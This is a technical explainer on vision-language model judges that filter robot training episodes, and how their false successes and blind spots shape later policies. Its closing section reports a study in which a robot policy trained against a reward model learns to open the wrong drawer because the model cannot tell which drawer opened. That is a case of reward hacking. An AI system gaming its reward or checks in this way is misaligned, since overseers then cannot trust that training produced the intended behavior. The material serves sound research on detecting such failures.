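| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

RoboJev and its parent model received ten frames of each attempt plus any final images from other cameras, while the GPT and Claude models received only four frames, so the newer models might do better with more images. As in FailBench, specialist training helped only on the robot it covered.

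Chen doesn't report false-positive rates separately, but balanced accuracy limits how high they can be. GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy of 93.3% on the SO-101 means that f was at most 0.13, so precision would be at least 65% for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time. On the unseen setups, its balanced accuracy of 77.8% allows f to be as high as 0.44 and precision as low as 36% at the same success rate. Chen has released the individual predictions, so other researchers could calculate the actual rates.

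Chen also tested the judges on videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared publicly. One person labeled 200 of them and could not tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65. On the 135 clear cases, RoboJev and the four GPT and Claude models were right 92.6% to 94.1% of the time. A judge in a training loop must also handle unclear episodes, and accuracy on the clear ones doesn't indicate how many false successes it would let through among them.

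### Which failures get through

Some false positives would be obvious to a person. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, to score attempts from 1 to 5. The model gave a 5 to an attempt to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel, although the video ended with the gripper apparently still holding the monkey above the towel. It also gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle of a drawer and the drawer stayed shut.

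When the researchers asked the model to describe these videos, it described the gripper placing the monkey on the towel and pulling on the drawer handle. Lee and colleagues suggest that it was describing how such a task usually goes instead of what happened. The model also made the opposite mistake, giving a score of only 2 to one attempt that did open the drawer.

In a picture, an object held just above its goal can look almost the same as one resting there. Mirchandani and colleagues' scripts ruled out this failure by requiring an open gripper. A judge that relies on images needs a view that shows the gap or frames that show the release. SOAR's judge had only the final frame. In Chen's test on unseen setups, RoboJev ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time with its usual images, but only 78% with final frames alone.

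A small gap can also be visible from one camera but hidden from another. In one FailBench episode, the robot had to put grapes in a box, but its gripper never closed. The grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers in one camera view, but the other two views showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B labeled the attempt a success despite receiving all three views. It also accepted an attempt that left a bolt only partly turned and another that left a toy at the mouth of a drawer.

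The evidence is mixed on whether judges notice when a robot picks up the wrong object. Navasardyan and colleagues looked through a sample of errors and found that judges mostly noticed a wrong object or color, but often missed a slipped grasp, an empty gripper or an object released in the wrong place. Their review had no fixed procedure and did not count the errors by type. In the subset where half of the failures involved a wrong object and half a wrong placement or state, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79 and GPT-4o only 0.57, so judges don't catch these failures reliably.

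The researchers also read Gemma-4-31B's written reasoning and found that it tended to default to success when the images were unclear. In one case, a robot failed to stack some objects, but the model's reasoning concluded that there was no reason to believe the attempt had failed. Longer reasoning did not prevent such mistakes. The reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

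## What does a policy learn from a failure labeled as a success?

A policy trained on a false success learns to repeat what the robot did in that episode, including the mistake. How often the mistake reappears depends on the type of policy and isn't always proportional to the number of false successes.

### Copying the mix or the average

In the earlier example, the judge accepted 48 episodes, 36 successes and 12 failures. If all 12 failures went wrong at the same point, when the gripper closed beside the block instead of around it, then a quarter of the recorded actions at that point are misses.

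The behavior cloning loss, −log π(aₜ | oₜ, g), is lowest on average when the policy gives each action a probability equal to its share of the data for that observation and goal. If a quarter of the grasps labeled as successes are misses, a policy that can represent several actions for the same observation therefore learns to miss a quarter of the time. Diffusion policies, a common example, start from random numbers and remove the noise in steps until an action remains, so one run can end in a good grasp and the next in a miss.

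Simpler networks output a single action, and training minimizes the squared difference between that action and the recorded actions, so the best output is their average. Suppose 36 successful grasps were centered on the block and 12 misses were all 4 cm to the left. The average is 12 × 4 / 48 = 1 cm to the left. If the gripper can still hold a block that is 1.5 cm off center, this policy succeeds every time, even though a quarter of its examples were failures. If half of the examples were failures, the average would be 2 cm off and the policy would miss every time, while a diffusion policy would miss half the time.

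These numbers assume that every miss was on the same side. Misses scattered evenly to the left and right would cancel out.

Averaging can also make a policy fail when its training data is correct. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, trained a small network to pick up a bowl and carry it to a plate in simulation. At first, the network averaged the upward movement toward a position above the bowl with the downward movement toward the grasp, and produced no coherent motion. Bedi fixed this by adding the current phase of the task to the network's input.

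### After the mistake

False successes also change what the policy does after something goes wrong. Suppose the gripper missed the block in 16 of the 48 accepted episodes. In four of them the robot tried again and succeeded, and in the other 12 it carried on to the bowl with an empty gripper. Those 12 failures are 25% of the accepted episodes but 75% of the examples of what to do after a miss.

A policy that faithfully copies these episodes misses in a third of its attempts and carries on without retrying after three quarters of those misses, so it fails 25% of the time. If a more slippery block doubles the number of misses, the failure rate doubles to 50%. Among the episodes with a miss, correct labels would have kept only the four in which the robot tried again, and a policy that faithfully copied those would recover from every miss.

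### Long failures and decisive steps

Training usually averages the loss over recorded time steps, so a long episode has more influence than a short one. Failed episodes are often long because the robot keeps moving until a time limit stops it. In Bedi's simulation, successful episodes took about 325 steps, while failed ones ran to the limit of 500. If c is the contamination, and failures and successes last L_f and L_s steps, then

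share of steps from failures = cL_f / (cL_f + (1 − c)L_s)

Failed episodes are longer in Bedi's data, so if 25% of the training episodes are failures, 34% of the training steps come from failures. Many of the extra steps come after the mistake, so they affect earlier decisions only if the observations look similar. SOAR's episodes all had the same time budget, which largely avoids the imbalance.

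The damage from imitating a failed episode comes from a few decisive steps, and most of the steps may be good. A robot that drops a bowl on the way to the plate has already approached, grasped and lifted it, and copying those movements does no harm.

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared two kinds of flaw in a simpler simulated pick-and-place task. In one experiment, 40% of the demonstrations had relatively minor flaws, such as shaky movements, a tremor or an early cutoff. In the other, the gripper opened too early in 40% of the demonstrations and dropped the object. Each policy was trained on 150 demonstrations and tested on 50 attempts with three random seeds.

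| Flaw in 40% of demonstrations | Success with flawed data | Success with clean data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor flaws | 55.3% | 72.0% | 16.7 points |
| Early release | 36.0% | 62.7% | 26.7 points |

Bedi's explanation is that most of the minor flaws push the arm in different directions and average out, but an early release is the same wrong action at the same stage each time, so more data doesn't remove its effect. The results for minor flaws varied widely between seeds, so the comparison between the two losses is less certain than it looks in the table.

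If the policy had copied the early releases in proportion, its success rate would have been 60% of 62.7%, or 37.6%, which is close to the measured 36.0%. The match may be a coincidence, because this network outputs a single action. In Bedi's bowl task, 64 of the 80 demonstrations dropped the bowl, and the policy succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a policy trained on the 16 good demonstrations. Proportional copying would have given about 19%. A network that outputs one action can do worse than that once failures are the majority, because the average action moves toward the failed one.

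### What the theory guarantees

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed how closely cloning with the log loss can match a demonstrator. In the simplest case, the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a finite set of policies Π that includes the demonstrator. With n recorded episodes and a total reward between 0 and R, the learner's average reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most a constant times

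R · log|Π| / n

For a task that either succeeds or fails, R is 1 and the reward is the success rate. The bound doesn't grow with episode length, and doubling the number of episodes halves it. Foster and colleagues also prove a bound for demonstrators that choose among actions at random, as one that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails might.

The guarantee covers only how well the policy matches the demonstrator, which doesn't have to be good at the task. If the demonstrator fails a quarter of the time, more data would bring the policy closer to failing a quarter of the time.

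The theorem also assumes unfiltered episodes from the demonstrator. Accepted episodes don't quite meet this condition, because the judge selects for luck as well as good actions. Russo's example of the two nearly equal actions showed that copying the actions in lucky episodes doesn't reproduce the luck.

Other researchers have tried to recover the good behavior from a contaminated dataset without knowing which episodes are bad. *Adaptive t-Momentum-based Optimization for Unknown Ratio of Outliers in Amateur Data* (2021) treats the data as a mixture of an expert's actions and an amateur's, and notes that the amateur's part biases the cloned policy. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) uses the same kind of mixture:

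data = α × expert + (1 − α) × non-expert, with 0.5 < α < 1

The expert has to supply more than half of the data, because without labels a learner can tell the expert's data from the rest only by assuming that the larger group is the good one.

Here α is a share of observations and actions, not of episodes. With the episode lengths from Bedi's bowl task, failures would supply half of the steps once they made up 39% of the episodes. Successes can also be a majority overall without being a majority at every position. In the earlier example of the block against the edge of the tray, 88% of all accepted episodes were successes, but only half of those at the edge were, so a method that sides with the majority has no majority to follow there.

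Plain cloning reproduces bad actions even when they are a minority of the data. If a bad action appears in 10% of the data, a diffusion policy copies it about 10% of the time.

### Changing the goal afterward

Hindsight goals, which SOAR used, offer some protection because training replaces the original goal g with a state that the robot reached later in the episode, g′:

−log π(aₜ | oₜ, g′)

If the robot leaves the block on the table instead of putting it in the bowl, the episode is still a correct example of moving the block to that spot. It teaches the policy little about what to do when its goal is a picture of the block in the bowl, but it also doesn't teach the policy that leaving the block on the table achieves that goal.

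The protection is only partial. If the robot took a clumsy route to the spot on the table, the policy learns that route. False successes also often look like real ones. When a judge accepts an episode because the block seems to be in the bowl when it is actually hanging just above, the relabeled goal looks much like a picture of the finished task. A policy asked to reach the real goal may then hold the block above the bowl.

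Using a goal image from another episode, as RoboCat could do with accepted episodes, removes the protection entirely. If the episode is a false success, the new goal image shows something the robot did not achieve in it.

Policies that follow written instructions have no such protection unless someone changes the instruction. A false success pairs "put the block in the bowl" with actions that did something else. *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the robot acts competently but the recording has the wrong instruction. In one example, the instruction is to place a bottle in a box, but the recording looks more like picking up a bottle. A judge that accepted a failed placement would create the same kind of mismatch.

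Their method compares each episode's video and robot movements with those of similar episodes. If the similar episodes mostly have a different instruction, the method flags the episode and suggests that instruction instead. On one real robot, the researchers collected 1,260 demonstrations of focusing on, moving to, picking up and placing a mug or a piece of paper. They then gave 30% of the demonstrations a wrong instruction and trained policies on three versions of the data.

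| Training data | Focus | Move to | Pick up | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions left in | 95% | 85% | 65% | 50% | 73.8% |
| Flagged episodes removed | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% | 78.8% |
| Flagged episodes relabeled | 100% | 100% | 95% | 65% | 90.0% |

Relabeling did better than removal, probably because it kept every recorded movement in the training set. But each single-stage result comes from only 20 attempts, and even the 95% confidence intervals for the 73.8% and 90.0% averages overlap slightly. Relabeling also works only if an instruction can usefully describe what the robot did, which excludes episodes in which the gripper closes on air.

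The same paper shows that wrong labels can do damage that ordinary tests miss. On one set of simulated tasks, policies succeeded 86.2% of the time when trained with the wrong instructions left in (unfiltered) and 83.2% when trained with the flagged episodes removed (filtered). Holk and colleagues suggest that the wrong instructions didn't lower success because the layout of the scene revealed which task to do. When they kept the layout but asked for a different object, the unfiltered policy succeeded 15.0% of the time and the filtered one 30.9%. The unfiltered policy grasped the object that usually went with the scene in 40.3% of attempts, compared with 14.3% for the filtered one.

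### Flipping the labels

*PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of wrong labels directly, though in a system that doesn't filter its training data. The policy learns to predict both actions and what the cameras will see next. A second network, called a critic, scores each stretch of 20 actions from the robot's practice. The best 30% for each task get a positive label and the rest get a negative one. The policy trains on both, with the label as an extra input, and at test time it always receives the positive label.

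The researchers then flipped some of the labels at random. They measured success on two simulated benchmarks: LIBERO-Plus, which changes details such as the lighting and camera position, and RoboTwin Random, which randomizes scenes for two-armed robots. For comparison, they also shuffled the labels within each task and, separately, trained the policy on the same episodes without labels. The figures are averages over five training runs.

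| Labels on the robot's practice | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|
| As the critic assigned them | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% flipped | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% flipped | 82.7% | 41.1% |
| Shuffled | 81.7% | 39.6% |
| No labels | 81.6% | 39.8% |

On LIBERO-Plus, flipping 20% of the critic's labels lowered the success rate from 87.0% to 82.7%, which removed about 80% of the 5.4 points those labels had added. Flipping 10% removed about 60%.

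This is partly because positive labels were a minority. If the flips hit both labels at the same rate, flipping 10% of 100 labels, 30 of them positive, leaves 27 correct positives and adds 7 wrong ones, so 21% of the positive examples are wrong. Flipping 20% leaves 24 and adds 14, so 37% are wrong. Human demonstrations kept their correct labels and made up three quarters of the training samples, which probably reduced the effect.

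These results don't directly show how false successes affect a filtered policy. Labels were flipped in both directions, so some good actions got negative labels, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of error. The labels also rank stretches of actions within a task, so a stretch from a failed episode can correctly receive a positive label. Zhao and colleagues note that systematic labeling errors in rare situations are a different risk from random flips.

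### True successes can be bad examples

A correctly labeled success can also be a bad example. All the demonstrations in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) succeeded, but some used strategies that a robot could not copy reliably, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl.

Their method, Demo-SCORE, first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it at several points during training. It then trains a small classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones using the robot's state, such as its joint positions. Finally, it uses the classifier to discard original demonstrations that resemble the policy's failures and trains a new policy on the rest.

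Chen and colleagues trained a simulated arm to put a square nut on a peg, using mixtures of human demonstrations and scripted ones that grasped the nut differently. Averaged over six mixtures, a policy trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 79.9% of the time. Adding the policy's own successful attempts to the training data, as in success-filtered behavior cloning, raised this to 88.2%. Removing some demonstrations instead, using Demo-SCORE, raised it to 94.4%.

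On four real tasks, Demo-SCORE raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points compared with training on all the demonstrations, with 30 trials per policy. In a strawberry-picking task, it mostly discarded demonstrations that approached from above, though a person checking those recordings would have had no reason to reject them.

In a self-training loop, even a perfect judge can therefore accept episodes that make the next policy worse. So the truth-filtered control is a fair baseline for measuring the judge's errors, but it doesn't show the best result the collected data could give.

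### When failures help

Failed episodes can improve a policy if training treats them differently from successes. PAVE used the critic's labels only when teaching the policy actions. It used every valid recording to train predictions of what the cameras will see, because a dropped block still shows accurately how blocks fall. The resulting policy reached 87.0% on LIBERO-Plus. Using only successful episodes for the predictions lowered the result to 83.5%, and using only positively labeled practice for both predictions and actions lowered it to 82.8%. Plain cloning of all the practice without labels reached 81.6%, hardly better than the 81.2% the policy reached before any practice.

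*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to use imperfect data. A diffusion policy trains on actions with different amounts of added noise. It learns the general plan from actions with a lot of noise, where only the overall path of the movement remains visible, and learns fine details, such as how to close the gripper, from actions with little noise.

Their method uses imperfect recordings only at the noise levels where they agree with the good ones. A recording with a sensible path but shaky movements contributes at high noise, while one that shows good grasping in the wrong task contributes at low noise. On two real tasks, with extra data from a large and uneven public dataset, the method outperformed the usual approach of mixing all the data by up to 33%. Wei and colleagues warn that plain mixing biases the policy even with the best possible weighting.

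Both methods need something that success-filtered behavior cloning lacks. PAVE needs a critic that can distinguish good actions from bad ones, and Wei and colleagues' method needs the imperfect data to be identified. False successes are not identified as imperfect, because the judge marked them as good. An engineer could trust only the human demonstrations and use every episode the judge accepted at limited noise levels. Wei and colleagues tested noisy movements, simulated data, data from the wrong task and large mixed datasets, but not failures that a judge had accepted.

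### Removing some of the failures

One response to false successes is to score the accepted episodes again and discard the worst. Bedi tested this with the 80 bowl demonstrations, 64 of which dropped the bowl. Bedi ranked the demonstrations with each of seven scoring rules and trained a policy on each rule's top 60. The table compares how well each rule detected the failures with how well the resulting policy performed. Detection is the chance that the rule ranked a random good demonstration above a random failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

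| Rule | What it looked at | Detection | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | How late the gripper first opened | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Ensemble | Gripper timing and smoothness combined | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbors | Similarity to the closest good demonstrations | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Trajectory alignment | Similarity to the average good demonstration | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | How smoothly the arm moved | 0.447 | 63.3% |
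| Isolation forest | Whether the actions were unusual | 0.440 | 3.3% |
| Entropy | How little the actions varied | 0.280 | 77.8% |

A rule's detection performance was almost unrelated to its policy's success rate. Their rank correlation is 0.07 when calculated from the table, whereas Bedi reports −0.14, but with seven rules neither figure differs meaningfully from zero. The isolation forest's policy was worse than the one from gripper timing, the best detector, although Bedi describes the gripper-timing policy as the worst of the seven.

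If the results are sound, the particular failures that remained after filtering mattered far more than their number. There were only 16 good demonstrations, so every rule's set of 60 contained at least 44 failures, or 73%, compared with 80% before filtering. Yet policies trained on some of these sets succeeded about 90% of the time, nearly as often as the policy trained only on good demonstrations. Bedi suggests that the gripper-timing rule kept the failures in which the gripper opened latest and discarded some good demonstrations.

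The evidence for that is limited to one simulated task, one type of mistake and three random seeds. The success rate for nearest neighbors had a standard deviation of 41.7 percentage points across the seeds. Three of the rules also used demonstrations known to be good as a reference, and a robot team trying to find its false successes would not have those labels.

The study also found that differences in recording length can distort tests of such rules. Before Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length, four of the seven rules separated good demonstrations from failures perfectly, because every failure ran to the time limit. After the cut, their detection scores ranged from 0.440 to 0.761.

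## Why can two judges with the same false-positive rate produce different policies?

The false-positive rate is an average over all of a policy's failures. One judge may accept a few failures of every type, while another rejects almost all failures except those of one type, which it nearly always accepts. If their overall rates are equal, one round of filtering gives both policies the same success rate. The policies diverge in later rounds because the second judge's policy now fails mostly in the way its judge misses.

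### Filtering by type

Suppose failures come in types, such as missing the block, dropping it on the way, or holding it just above the bowl. Type i makes up a share xᵢ of the policy's episodes, and the judge accepts a share fᵢ of them. The judge accepts a share A of all episodes, where

A = rp + f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + …

For an idealised policy that reproduces the accepted episodes in proportion, one round changes the shares to

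new xᵢ = xᵢ · fᵢ / A

new p = p · r / A

This is the one-round calculation for precision, done separately for each type. A type's share of episodes grows in a round if fᵢ is greater than A and shrinks if fᵢ is smaller. When the policy is weak, A is low, so even a type that the judge usually rejects can grow. If A is 0.3, for example, a type the judge accepts 40% of the time makes up a larger share of the next policy's episodes.

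A rises as the policy improves, so a type that grows at first may shrink later. For the long run, it is easier to compare a type with the successes, because A cancels:

xᵢ / p after n rounds = (xᵢ / p at the start) × (fᵢ / r)ⁿ

If fᵢ is below r, that type of failure eventually vanishes. If they are equal, the ratio of that failure to success never changes. If fᵢ is above r, the failure eventually displaces the successes.

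*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for image generators. In its model, people pick their favorite from several generated images, and the next generator trains on the picks. If people choose from a very large number of images, each round multiplies an image's probability by a weight that rises with its appeal, then divides by the average weight. This weight corresponds to fᵢ in the filtering formula. After many rounds, the generator produces only the images with the highest weight, in the same proportions as the first generator did. A later analysis, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025), reaches the same limit when it ignores differences between people's tastes.

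That limit applies when training uses only the selected data. Ferbach and colleagues also found that the generator improves without collapsing onto the highest-weight images when the training sets keep some fixed reference data. For a robot, the reference data would be the original demonstrations. If successful demonstrations make up a share d of every training set, then by the same algebra a failure type survives only if (1 − d)fᵢ is greater than r. With r = 0.9 and a quarter of the data from demonstrations, even a failure that the judge always accepts would eventually disappear, but only if the policy copies the whole mixture exactly.

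### Two judges, one false-positive rate

Suppose a policy succeeds in 30% of its episodes. Another 60% are obvious failures, and the remaining 10% are failures in the judge's blind spot. The judge accepts 90% of successes, 2% of obvious failures and 90% of blind-spot failures. In 1,000 episodes, it accepts 270 successes, 12 obvious failures and 90 blind-spot failures. It therefore accepts 102 of the 700 failures, a false-positive rate of 0.146.

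A second judge also accepts 90% of successes but makes random errors, accepting 14.6% of every type of failure. Like the first judge, it accepts 270 successes and 102 failures, so the two have the same recall, false-positive rate, accuracy and precision on this policy.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, judge with random errors | 30% | 73% | 94% | 99% |
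| Success rate, judge with a blind spot | 30% | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| Blind-spot failures, judge with a blind spot | 10% | 24% | 25% | 25% |

In the blind-spot case, the first round removes almost all the obvious failures, so 88% of the remaining failures are in the blind spot. The judge's false-positive rate on the new policy is therefore about 80%, although the judge hasn't changed. Because it accepts successes and blind-spot failures equally often, later rounds leave their ratio at three to one, as it was at the start.

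This judge accepts 37% of the first policy's episodes, 87% of the second's and 90% of the third's, so a team relying on its verdicts might not notice that the true success rate stalls at 75%.

The long-run result depends on how the blind spot's acceptance rate compares with recall. The next table shows the share of episodes that are blind-spot failures for different values of these two rates.

| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
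|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9, blind spot accepted 60% of the time | 10% | 17.5% | 13% | 9% | 6% |
| r = 0.9, blind spot accepted 90% of the time | 10% | 24% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| r = 0.6, blind spot accepted 90% of the time | 10% | 32% | 43% | 53% | 63% |

In the first row, the blind spot grows in round one because its acceptance rate of 0.6 is above the judge's average of 0.34. By the second round the average is 0.82, so the blind spot shrinks. Someone who compared the policies after only one round might conclude that the loop makes this type of failure more common, but two more rounds would bring it below its starting share.

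In the last row, the success rate rises from 30% to 64% in the first round, then falls to 57%, 47% and 37%. The judge's low recall causes the decline, because it accepts failures in its blind spot more often than real successes. More practice can't make up for this, though it can make up for successes missed in a single round.

### A test with shuffled errors

Guan and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the training episodes to test whether the pattern of a judge's errors matters. In their simulated stacking and tray tasks, an attempt counted as a success only if the 4 cm cube was in the right place, at rest and no longer in the gripper.

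The policy was a script that moved the arm, much simpler than a neural network. In each attempt, it randomly chose whether to aim at the goal or the table, how far off center to be, how high to release the cube, whether to release it at all, and how far to retreat. In each round, the arm made 100 attempts in fresh scenes. Guan and colleagues kept the accepted attempts and refitted the probabilities of these choices to them, a simple form of success-filtered behavior cloning. After six rounds, they ran 100 new attempts and scored them using the cube's position as recorded by the simulator.

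The judges were two open vision-language models, Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL-8B (8 billion). Each was given the final image of an episode and asked whether the robot had completed the instruction. The image came from either a low camera facing the robot or an oblique one above and to the side. Testing both judges on two tasks with both cameras gave eight settings.

Before training anything, the team rendered 348 finished attempts from several cameras to find each judge's blind spots. The most common were hovers, in which the gripper still holds the cube above the goal, and cubes lying on the table behind the goal. The camera determined which of these a judge accepted. The oblique view mostly hid hovers, and the low front view mostly hid cubes behind the goal.

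The four ways of choosing episodes were:

- **Truth-filtered:** the simulator's labels decide, so every accepted attempt is a real success.
- **Judge-filtered:** the vision-language model decides.
- **Random noise:** a random draw accepts successes and failures at the judge's average rates, measured beforehand on separate attempts.
- **Shuffled errors:** the judge labels the 100 attempts, then the program randomly reassigns its acceptances among the successes and, separately, among the failures. The numbers of accepted successes and accepted failures stay the same, but different attempts receive the verdicts.

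Truth-filtered training ended with 97.0% success. With random noise, success was between 94.6% and 96.4%, and blind-spot failures ended within 1.4 percentage points of their level under truth-filtering. Judge-filtered training left these failures 0.6 to 14.0 points above that level in six of the seven settings where the team had found a blind spot.

Judge-filtering usually still reduced the blind-spot failures, by 2.2 to 14.6 points from their starting rates. They became more common in only one of the seven settings, where the 8B judge viewed the tray from the front camera. A typical blind spot in this experiment slowed the removal of a failure, as in the first row of the previous table, but did not make that failure dominant.

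The comparison with shuffled errors most closely matches the case of two judges with the same false-positive rate. Guan and colleagues ran it later, with five runs per setting. The failure columns show the share of final attempts that ended in the failure types the team had singled out for that setting, and the difference is in percentage points.

| Judge, task, camera | Failures counted | Judge's own errors | Shuffled errors | Difference (95% interval) | Success, own errors | Success, shuffled errors |
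|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, stack, front | Behind | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.6) | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 27B, stack, oblique | Hover | 5.6% | 2.0% | 3.6 (1.6 to 5.6) | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| 27B, tray, front | Hover | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.2 (−3.2 to 3.2) | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| 27B, tray, oblique | Edge, hover | 16.0% | 10.0% | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.8) | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| 8B, stack, front | Behind, hover | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.6 (−1.4 to 5.4) | 92.4% | 94.4% |
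| 8B, stack, oblique | Hover | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.2 (0.8 to 5.8) | 85.6% | 93.8% |
| 8B, tray, front | Behind | 15.4% | 1.2% | 14.2 (6.0 to 21.4) | 75.8% | 92.8% |
| 8B, tray, oblique | Edge, hover | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) | 96.4% | 97.0% |

The difference is clearly above zero in four of the eight settings. In the worst setting, the policy reached 75.8% success with the judge's own errors and 92.8% when the program shuffled them. The other four settings show little or no effect, although five runs are too few to rule out an effect.

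The judge with the lower average false-positive rate didn't always produce the better policy. Across all the test images, the 27B judge accepted about 10% of failures and the 8B judge about 21%. Yet with the tray and the oblique camera, training on the 27B judge's verdicts ended at 83.4% success, while training on the 8B judge's ended at 96.4%.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Guan and colleagues also tried to predict their results by multiplying each failure type by a fixed acceptance rate in each round. The predicted share of blind-spot failures was off by 5.1 percentage points on average, compared with 7.8 points when assuming no change. The calculation was therefore useful, but it missed badly where the errors mattered. For the 27B judge with the tray and the oblique camera, it predicted that 0.3% of final attempts would be blind-spot failures, but the actual figure was 16.0%.

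The acceptance rates had changed during training. On the test images, this judge accepted the blind-spot failures 45% as often as successes, which over six rounds would reduce the ratio of these failures to successes to less than 1% of its starting value. But on the starting policy's own attempts, it accepted them 82% as often, and by the fifth round 97% as often, close to the point where a failure type persists indefinitely. In another setting, the test images gave too high a figure, 71% compared with 7% on the starting policy's own attempts.

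Failures of one type, such as "hover", can look very different. A cube held well above the tray is easy to recognize as a failure, but the rim can hide the gap beneath a cube held just above the floor. Hovers became harder to detect even when the team trained only on correct labels.

Two quite different judges can therefore both accept 60% of hovers. One accepts each hover with 60% probability, and the share of hovers follows the earlier sequence of 10%, 17.5%, 13% and 9%. The other always accepts the six hovers in ten that are low and always rejects the rest. After one round, the only hovers in an exact copy of the accepted episodes are low ones, which the judge will accept again. If its verdicts on the other episodes are just as consistent, further filtering changes nothing, and the share of hovers stays at 17.5%.

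Another problem is that a policy chooses actions, while the type formula counts outcomes. Suppose a robot either tries to put the block in the bowl, which succeeds half the time, or hovers with it above the bowl, which never succeeds but looks like a success. With the earlier acceptance rates of 0.9 for successes, 0.02 for obvious failures and 0.9 for the blind spot, the judge accepts 46% of the real attempts and 90% of the hovering episodes.

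If the robot starts with 10% hovers and copies the accepted actions, hovers make up 18% of its attempts after one round, 30% after two, 45% after three and 62% after four. The success rate falls from 45% to 19%. The type formula predicts that the mixture stays constant, because the judge accepts hovers and successes equally often. That formula assumes that a policy can reproduce a success reliably, but here it can reproduce only an attempt that succeeds half the time. Real policies probably fall between these two cases, since practice also makes honest attempts more reliable.

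This may help explain the worst setting in the table. In the test images, the 8B judge accepted every success in the tray and every cube lying behind it, so the type formula predicts that the two would keep their original ratio. Before training, 271 of 400 sampled tray attempts succeeded and 15 ended behind the tray, so the failure should have made up about 5% of the final mixture, but it averaged 15.4%. The judge always accepted a cube placed behind the tray, but it rejected some failures that came from aiming at the tray. Chance also played a large part, because the failure's final share was 0% in one of the five runs and 31% in another.

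### How far the robot result goes

The experiment took place in simulation, with two simple tasks and a scripted controller that had only a few adjustable numbers. The refitting step also affected the results because it capped the chance of releasing the cube at 98%, so at least 2% of the attempts aimed at the goal kept holding it, whatever the judge accepted.

The shuffled control isn't perfectly matched either. The program shuffled the errors within each round's own attempts, but after the first round the two policies made different attempts, and their later error rates could differ too. The control therefore measures the effect of shuffling on the whole loop and can't isolate the effect of the error pattern at a fixed rate. The team also didn't adjust the confidence intervals for the eight comparisons.

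A small trial with a neural network showed much smaller differences. Guan and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 300 scripted demonstrations of stacking, and an early version succeeded in 77.5% of 200 test scenes. After one round of retraining, the success rate was 97.5% with correct labels, 97.0% with the 8B judge and 93.5% with a filter that chose episodes at random.

The judge had little chance to do harm in that trial. In a separate set of 500 attempts, only three of the early policy's 132 failures were hovers. The trial was also a single training run, so it doesn't settle whether blind spots matter less for neural policies or whether this policy didn't fail in ways the judge mistook for success.

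### When training opens the wrong drawer

Reinforcement learning experiments on neural robot policies give stronger evidence, although reinforcement learning updates a policy differently from filtering. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the policy sometimes pulled that one instead. The reward was a score that a model called Robometer gave each attempt, based on eight images and the instruction.

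Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers instead rewarded the policy for how far the correct drawer had actually opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Another reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern as Robometer.

The same policies then ran on a real arm without further training. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the Robometer policies 24.2%, and the policies trained on the true outcome 10.0%. Success rates were low in every condition, between 10.8% and 20.0%.

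An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The usual measure for such scores is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850, compared with .5 for random guessing, but it fell to .539 when successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure mostly measured how well Robometer recognized the other 352 of the 424 failures, most of which made little progress and got low scores.

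Robometer apparently detected that a drawer had opened but not which one. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

The researchers explain the result with a formula much like the one for filtering by type. Their training method rewards high scores but penalizes moving far from the starting policy, and a constant β sets the strength of the penalty. For the best policy under this rule, the share of each outcome changes from its starting value to

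new share = old share × (average of e^(score/β) for that outcome) / (average of e^(score/β) for all attempts)

The exponential replaces the acceptance rate fᵢ, and its overall average replaces A. If the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is higher than the average for all attempts, which was .32. Wrong-drawer failures averaged .61 and successes .64, so both became more common and the other failures became less common. Wrong-drawer failures increased despite scoring lower than successes, just as a blind spot can become more common in the first round of filtering without a higher acceptance rate than successes.

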